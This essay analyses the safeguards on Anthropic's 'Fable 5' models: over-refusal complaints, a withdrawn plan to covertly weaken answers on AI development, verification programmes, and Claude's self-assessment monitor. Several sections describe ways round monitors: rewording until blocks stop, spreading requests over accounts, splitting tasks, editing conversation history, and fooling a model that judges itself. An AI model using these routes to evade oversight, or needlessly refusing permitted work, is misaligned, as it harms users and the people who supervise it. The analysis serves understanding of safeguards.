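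Claburn (2026) notes in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that refusals of harmless questions had already annoyed security researchers after earlier model releases. With Fable 5, they complained openly that the safeguards were too strict for legitimate security work, according to a TechCrunch report that the website AI Catalog summarises. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the security firm CovertSwarm replied in *Claude Fable 5* that "that 5% is the job" for anyone doing security work.

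The 5% figure counts sessions, so a session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with ten. If 1,000 sessions contained 20 requests each, and 50 of those sessions had one flag, 5% of sessions but only 0.25% of requests would be affected. Some of the flags will have been correct, so the 5% is not a false-positive rate either.

A much lower figure, 0.05% of queries, also circulates. It matches the share of traffic that Anthropic's earlier safeguard flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, six months before Fable 5 came out. The system card's section on Fable 5's new safeguards contains neither number, though its original version estimated that the safeguard for AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

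AI Catalog, citing The Decoder, gives a higher figure, reporting that the filters block roughly 9% of all requests. If fewer than 5% of sessions had a flag, those sessions would have to be nearly twice as long as average, with every request in them blocked, to reach 9%. That is unlikely, because an app conversation moves to Opus after the first flag. The 9% probably describes a different set of requests.

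Whatever their exact rate, these interventions lost Anthropic some business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### Hidden limits on AI development

For AI development, Anthropic originally chose a different enforcement action, in which Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user wouldn't be told. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which says Anthropic might do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or lightly retraining it. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

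Anthropic restricted the subject because Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that wouldn't stop people who are willing to break them. The classifiers cover a narrow range of work, such as designing specialised AI chips or building the software that trains a model across many machines.

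Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism of the covert limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while sabotaging everyone else's. Others feared that academic researchers could no longer test the model properly.

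Late on 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic gave in and announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic also said in a statement, which *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces, that it had hidden the safeguards because "making the safeguards visible makes them easier to work around". An attacker who sees a notice can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier has to flag a wide range of similar requests, including many harmless ones. A hidden safeguard gives the attacker less to learn from, so it can be narrower. Anthropic said this had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives", and warned that the visible version would have more.

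The argument is sound but incomplete, because secrecy also hides mistakes from honest users. People could complain about "What is protein?" because a notice told them that Opus had answered. Noqta cites such complaints as evidence against hidden restrictions, but if the restriction had been hidden, most of these users would not have known to complain. An engineer who gets poor code from a secretly weakened model will probably blame the model or her own instructions. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim about very few false positives, and a published test of Fable 5's skill at AI research might have measured the safeguard's effect instead.

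It is also unclear why fallbacks for AI development needed more secrecy than those for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Attackers in those fields can also learn from a notice, yet Anthropic had accepted visible fallbacks for them from the start.

The extra false positives may not have lasted. By September 2026, the help page listed AI development, biology and distillation among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false-positive rates. But the page gives no rates, and Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate from the system card's section on these safeguards without replacing it.

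Anthropic now discourages probing without hiding anything. In those three categories, it charges for a blocked request even if Fable 5 hasn't begun to answer. This makes thousands of attempts expensive for an attacker, but users also pay when the classifier flags a harmless request by mistake.

A visible fallback didn't satisfy everyone. In a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, wanted Anthropic to stop restricting use of the model for AI research altogether. Howard's objection also applies to a visible restriction, because it concerns who may use the model for that research.

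### The biology update of August 2026

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had consulted experts, rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work.

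Most requests about virology, toxicology and the design of drugs or other molecules still go to Opus, which for biology now means the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology. The company says this is because legitimate and dangerous research can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom.

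The announcement does not show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no recall figure for either version. The 85% reduction doesn't settle the question either, because dangerous requests are presumably rare. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests or only five.

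A diagram in the announcement shows the classifier's boundary moving to allow more requests, and Anthropic says the classifier has also become better at distinguishing harmless biology from dual-use work. Moving the boundary tends to let more harmful requests through, though a better classifier can avoid this. Finding out which effect was larger would require running both versions on the same harmful requests. Most of what the new version lets through is probably harmless because the original margin was so wide, but this is inferred from the design rather than measured.

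Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% as the reduction in flags on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, not in all biology-related fallbacks. If that is right, we can infer even less from the figure about how the classifier handles advanced research.

### Fable 5.1 and a changed rule

Any user may ask Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them. In June, getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities counted as a bypass of its safeguards. A detector could label the request the same way in both months, but the policy now assigns it a different action.

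Opus still handles requests to generate exploits, look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, or carry out penetration tests, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction comes from the new rule, so it doesn't measure how much the detector improved. The announcement also includes a figure of 60% fewer false positives, but fewer interventions doesn't necessarily mean fewer false positives, because under the old rule a flag on someone looking for vulnerabilities was correct, however frustrating.

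Anthropic measures Fable 5.1's improvement against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably include the classifier from late June that flagged more ordinary coding. Some of the improvement may therefore only reverse that change. The reversal can't explain all of it, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that false positives are also below their level at Fable 5's launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor.

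Neither Anthropic nor its outside testers found a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is useful evidence about determined attackers, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses a plainly worded harmful request.

Anthropic added a measure against distillation that doesn't depend on detecting intent. People had extracted Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer do this. As with Eurostar's chatbot, restricting changes to the conversation's history blocks a technique that a better classifier might not stop.

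The remaining safeguards lower Fable 5.1's benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the difference presumably comes mostly from tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

### The same request from a verified user

A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask for the same penetration test. A classifier that reads only their messages can't tell them apart, so Anthropic relies on information about who is asking. Organisations and professionals can apply to a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic gives those it accepts models with looser safeguards in their field.

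| Request | Ordinary user of Fable 5.1 | Verified professional |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test | Fable 5.1 answers | No verification needed |
| Find a flaw in source code | Fable 5.1 answers | No verification needed |
| Design a drug molecule | Usually falls back to Opus 5 | Life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 |
| Carry out a penetration test | Usually falls back to Opus 4.8 | Security teams can use a model with reduced cyber safeguards |

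In the last two rows, the detected intent is the same and only the enforcement action differs. The policy engine needs the user's status as well as the intent label, just as the train company's bot has to check whose booking a passenger is asking about. A verified life scientist gets looser safeguards only for biology, so she still can't use the model to write exploits.

Verification lets Anthropic keep a strict threshold for the public while giving some professionals access to its best model. But it moves some of the risk from the classifier to the vetting. Someone else can gain access to a verified account, and an approved organisation may employ someone with bad intentions. The quality of the checks matters a great deal, as Anthropic found when vendors poorly screened contractors while the biology classifiers were off. By default, Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days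 to look for misuse.

The programmes started slowly. By August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists, but other researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus models. When Mythos 5.1 launched, the cyber programme still offered only Opus and Sonnet models, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now both apply for the newest Mythos model. Questions about designing a drug still usually go to Opus if they come from a biologist Anthropic hasn't vetted, even when her work is harmless.

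## Claude's self-assessment, which flags without blocking

Fable 5's classifiers act while a user waits for an answer, so a false positive can deny her the better model. In June 2026, the month it released Fable 5, Anthropic also started running a detector called *self-assessment*. Its only enforcement action is to flag a conversation for later review, so a false positive doesn't interrupt the user. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

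### A verdict after every answer

When Claude finishes an answer, the system adds a hidden instruction for the same model to judge the conversation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali article based on an India Today report, explains that Claude reviews the whole conversation, including its own answer. If nothing looks harmful, it marks the conversation as normal. Otherwise it writes a short verdict, which the user doesn't see.

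Suppose a passenger gets the train company's bot to tell him where a stranger is sitting. A verdict with the fields that Business Today lists might look like this:

| Field | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Disclosure of personal data |
| Priority | High |
| Refused | No |
| Reason | The user asked for another passenger's seat and got it |

This loses much less information than the label "booking" would. The third field matters because it separates attempts from successes. If the bot had refused, reviewers would only have to decide whether to monitor the passenger. Since it answered, they know that the other safeguards failed and that they may need to warn someone.

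### Why the check costs so little

Before a language model can answer a message, it has to process the conversation so far, and it can store the results. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code manual that a model with stored results reuses them and fully processes only what has changed. If the hidden instruction comes at the end, nothing before it changes, so the model can reuse the earlier results.

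If a conversation is 5,000 tokens long, the instruction 200 and the verdict 10, a separate model would have to process all 5,210 tokens, while Claude has to process only the last 210, or 4% of them. The real saving in computation is somewhat smaller, because Claude still has to use the stored results from the conversation while it judges.

According to Prothom Alo, each check uses 10 extra tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation required. Ten tokens are too few for a verdict with a written reason, so that figure is probably an average over mostly harmless conversations. If a normal verdict took 9 tokens, a flag took 100, and Claude flagged about 1% of conversations, the average would be about 10.

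Prothom Alo contrasts the extra compute self-assessment needs with the much larger amounts earlier safeguards needed, but Anthropic's probe-based classifier system adds only about 1%. Self-assessment therefore doesn't use less compute than the newest real-time safeguards, although it covers many more kinds of harm than those classifiers, which were built to catch weapons-related harm.

Only the model that produced the stored results can use them. A different model would have to read the conversation from the start, so an independent judge would cost Anthropic more.

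### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Prothom Alo gives the same figures as shares of all harmful conversations, omitting that they cover only those the classifier flagged. The classifier also makes mistakes, so the 78% measures how often self-assessment agrees with its flags.

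The true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose the expensive classifier flags 1,000 conversations and self-assessment flags 780 of them. If 100 of the 1,000 were harmless and self-assessment flagged none of them, it caught 780 of 900 harmful conversations, or 87%. But if all 1,000 were harmful and both detectors missed another 200 harmful conversations, it caught 780 of 1,200, or 65%. Such shared misses are likely if the expensive classifier is also a version of Claude, as several of Anthropic's earlier classifiers were.

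The false-positive rate has a similar problem. According to Anthropic, self-assessment has caught misuse that purpose-built classifiers missed (O'Shei, 2026, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*). If the expensive classifier missed some of the same cases, the comparison would have counted those correct flags as false positives.

Self-assessment caught 94% of the high-priority conversations, so it must have caught less than its overall 78% of the less urgent ones. If a quarter of the 1,000 were high-priority, it would have caught 235 of those 250 and 545 of the other 750, or about 73%. When the number of reviewers is limited, it is better to miss less urgent conversations than high-priority ones.

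Anthropic trained Claude for this task on examples. To test whether it could recognise harms that the examples didn't include, researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still caught 90% of these threats, according to Prothom Alo. A classifier with a fixed list of labels couldn't have done this, but Claude had presumably read a lot about fraud and hacking before this training began. The result suggests that Claude can apply what it already knows without examples of each harm, but not that it would recognise a danger nobody has written about. It also doesn't show that Claude is better at unfamiliar harms than familiar ones, because the 90% and the 78% probably come from different sets of conversations.

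### Why most flags are wrong

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the published rates hold for ordinary traffic. In a million conversations:

- 1,000 are harmful, and self-assessment flags 78% of them, or 780.
- 999,000 are harmless, and it flags 1% of them, or 9,990.
- Of the 10,770 flags, 780 are correct, or about 7%.

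In general, if b is the share of conversations that are harmful (the *base rate*), r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The one in 1,000 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Harmful conversations | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
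| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Better recall would barely make the flags more reliable. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the detector caught every harmful one, only 9% of the conversations it flagged would be harmful. Halving the false-positive rate instead would help more, but would raise that share only to 13.5%.

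If every flag blocked an answer, the system would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations in a million. Anthropic's probe-based system, which does block, flagged only about 500 exchanges in a million. Far more false flags are acceptable when flags are only recorded, provided that someone can find the correct ones.

### Reviewing flags in groups

Reviewers can look at accounts instead of single conversations. Suppose a million conversations come from 20,000 accounts, 50 from each, and the 1,000 harmful ones come from 100 of those accounts, ten from each. The reviewers open an account only if it has at least five flags.

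A harmless account gets half a flag on average. If false flags fall at random, only about one harmless account in 7,000 will reach five flags, or about three of the 19,900. An account with ten harmful conversations gets nearly eight correct flags on average, and about 99% of such accounts will reach five. The reviewers would therefore open about 102 accounts, and 99 of them would contain harmful conversations, even though only 7% of the same detector's single flags were correct.

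In practice, however, false flags don't fall at random. A crime novelist or a virologist may set off the detector every day. If one harmless account in 100 belonged to someone like that, another 199 accounts would reach five flags, and only about a third of the accounts reviewers opened would involve misuse. That is still much better than 7%, and a reviewer who reads several conversations from one account can usually tell whether the user is a novelist or a criminal.

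When Anthropic investigated the contractors' unfiltered access, it too grouped flags by who had produced them, which left few enough unexplained cases for staff to read them all. Grouping can also show how large a case is, which reviewers could hardly judge from one flagged conversation. Prothom Alo reports that in August alone, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that involved a single customer, and that Anthropic reported them to law enforcement.

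People can avoid this kind of review by spreading their requests over many accounts. They can also split a task into parts that each look harmless, which may leave no flags to group.

### What happens when a flag blocks the answer

Anthropic also tested self-assessment against attackers. According to Prothom Alo, the attackers succeeded in 79% of cases with no safeguard, 54% with self-assessment alone, and 25% with a separate safeguard that blocks harmful activity as it happens. A silent flag can't stop an attack, so self-assessment could presumably block in this test.

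Self-assessment stopped roughly a third of the attacks that would have worked without a safeguard, and the separate safeguard stopped roughly two thirds. A third is far below the 78% that self-assessment achieved on Fable 5's conversations. This must be partly because attackers try to avoid detection, while many people who misuse a chatbot just ask for what they want.

Feedback to the attacker probably matters too. Suppose a detector catches each attempt independently with 78% probability, and an attacker is willing to make five attempts.

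- **If a flag blocks the answer,** he knows at once that an attempt has failed and rewords it. The chance that at least one of the five gets through is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%.
- **If a flag is silent,** he gets his answer at the first attempt but doesn't know whether he has been caught. If he makes all five attempts anyway, the chance that none of them leaves a flag is 0.22⁵, or about 0.05%.

The detector therefore does little to stop an attacker but is useful for recording what he tried. The flag stays secret only until Anthropic acts on it, since an attacker who loses his account can guess why.

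The separate safeguard may have done so much better because it had more training on cyberattacks, or because it was a different model and therefore harder to fool. Feedback to the attacker doesn't explain the difference, since an attacker can see the safeguard's blocks too.

Blocking would also slow Claude down, because self-assessment starts only when the answer is complete and the system would have to hold back every answer until then.

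### The model as its own judge

O'Shei thinks self-assessment has a "circular dependency". Small moderation models often misunderstand context, he writes, but they are isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. When Claude reviews a conversation, the attacker's text is still in it, so if that text has already persuaded Claude to answer, the review will help only if it undoes the persuasion.

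Whether this is a serious problem depends on why the model gave the answer. In a study of how models behave in simulated deployments, Anthropic distinguishes a model that fails to recognise a harm from one that recognises it and proceeds anyway. Self-assessment can catch the second failure, because the model only has to give a judgment. It can do little about the first, because if Claude believed that a request came from a hospital's security team, it will probably still believe so when it assesses itself.

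Models often answer requests that they can recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which describes a test of systems for supervising language models, found that Claude 3.7 did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. Asking general models whether a question was harmful also worked much better than using specialised commercial products, some of which caught almost nothing when a harmful question was put plainly. These results favour using a capable model as the judge, and suggest that a model can comply with a harmful request and still judge it accurately. But the models are old, and judging a user's question is easier than judging a long conversation in which the model has already sided with the attacker.

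The attack figures give O'Shei some support. Attacks succeeded 68% as often with self-assessment as with no safeguard (54/79), so self-assessment usually missed the attacks that fooled Claude. With the separate safeguard, they succeeded 32% as often (25/79). If self-assessment had missed these attacks as rarely as it missed conversations on Fable 5, its figure would have been 22%. The attackers' rewording may account for some of the difference, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of using one model for both jobs.

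Business Today reports that Anthropic expects self-assessment to miss some harmful activity, especially when people deliberately try to get around it, and still relies on its real-time safeguards to prevent harm. Anthropic also argues that the assessments will improve as its models do. This should help with misunderstandings, since a more capable model will recognize more cover stories. But the assessments won't be any more independent, because whatever still fools the new model when it answers may also fool it when it assesses the conversation.

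O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment, for subtle misuse that builds over many turns, with fixed controls that users cannot bypass by persuading the model. He also points out that a business relying only on its provider's self-assessment cannot independently verify the results. But even a silent check by the same model can provide some independent evidence about the other safeguards. If Claude repeatedly reports giving answers that the biology classifiers should have stopped, those classifiers may not be running. Such reports could have exposed the gap on the contractors' platforms, but only if the marker that turned off blocking had left self-assessment running.

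### What a later review cannot undo

By the time self-assessment flags a conversation, the user has the answer and may have copied the code or sent the fraudulent email. If Claude was working as an agent, it may have deleted files or moved money. A reviewer can suspend the account, warn a victim or inform the police, but can't take the answer back.

How much this matters depends on how long the harm takes. If building a biological weapon takes weeks or months of a model's help, as OpenAI expects, a review within a few days could still interrupt the work. The same review would come too late for a stalker who needs only one answer to get an address. The August case involved more than 100,000 incidents and averaged over 3,000 a day, so even a one-day delay can matter a great deal when a customer automates the abuse. Prothom Alo doesn't report how many of those requests Claude refused or how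 quickly Anthropic acted.

A late flag can still protect other people. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, when the company's detection processes find harmful outputs, its safeguards staff can work with the teams that train Claude to change what training rewards, or adjust the instructions of models already in use. The record of whether Claude refused helps them find the requests it should have turned down.

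### Who keeps the flagged conversations

Anthropic says that self-assessment collects no additional data from users, because it reviews conversations that Claude has already processed. But Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 93% of the flagged conversations would be harmless, and the users wouldn't know they had been flagged. The verdict is also new information about a person. A record that wrongly links someone to suspected fraud can harm them if the wrong people see it.

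Reviewing conversations in groups requires keeping them for some time. Anthropic's staff finished an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, according to the company's frontier safety roadmap. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi points out that when Fable 5 came out in June, users had to accept that the company would keep their data for 30 days, and lists this among four good reasons not to use the model.

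In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer option for businesses with confidential data, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers on 23 November 2026. Like Claude's self-assessment, it flags possible misuse for later review, though Abdullahi doesn't say whether it uses self-assessment. The customer stores the conversations and holds the encryption keys. An automated monitor looks for patterns across many requests, which could catch an attacker who has divided a task into harmless-looking parts. When it finds something, it reports the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. The customer's security team reads those conversations and tells Anthropic what it found. Anthropic sees only data about the monitoring, not the conversations.

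This protects confidential material, but it creates another independence problem. A company's security team has good reason to investigate a rogue employee or a stolen password. If the company itself is misusing Claude, however, the team is reviewing evidence against its own employer.
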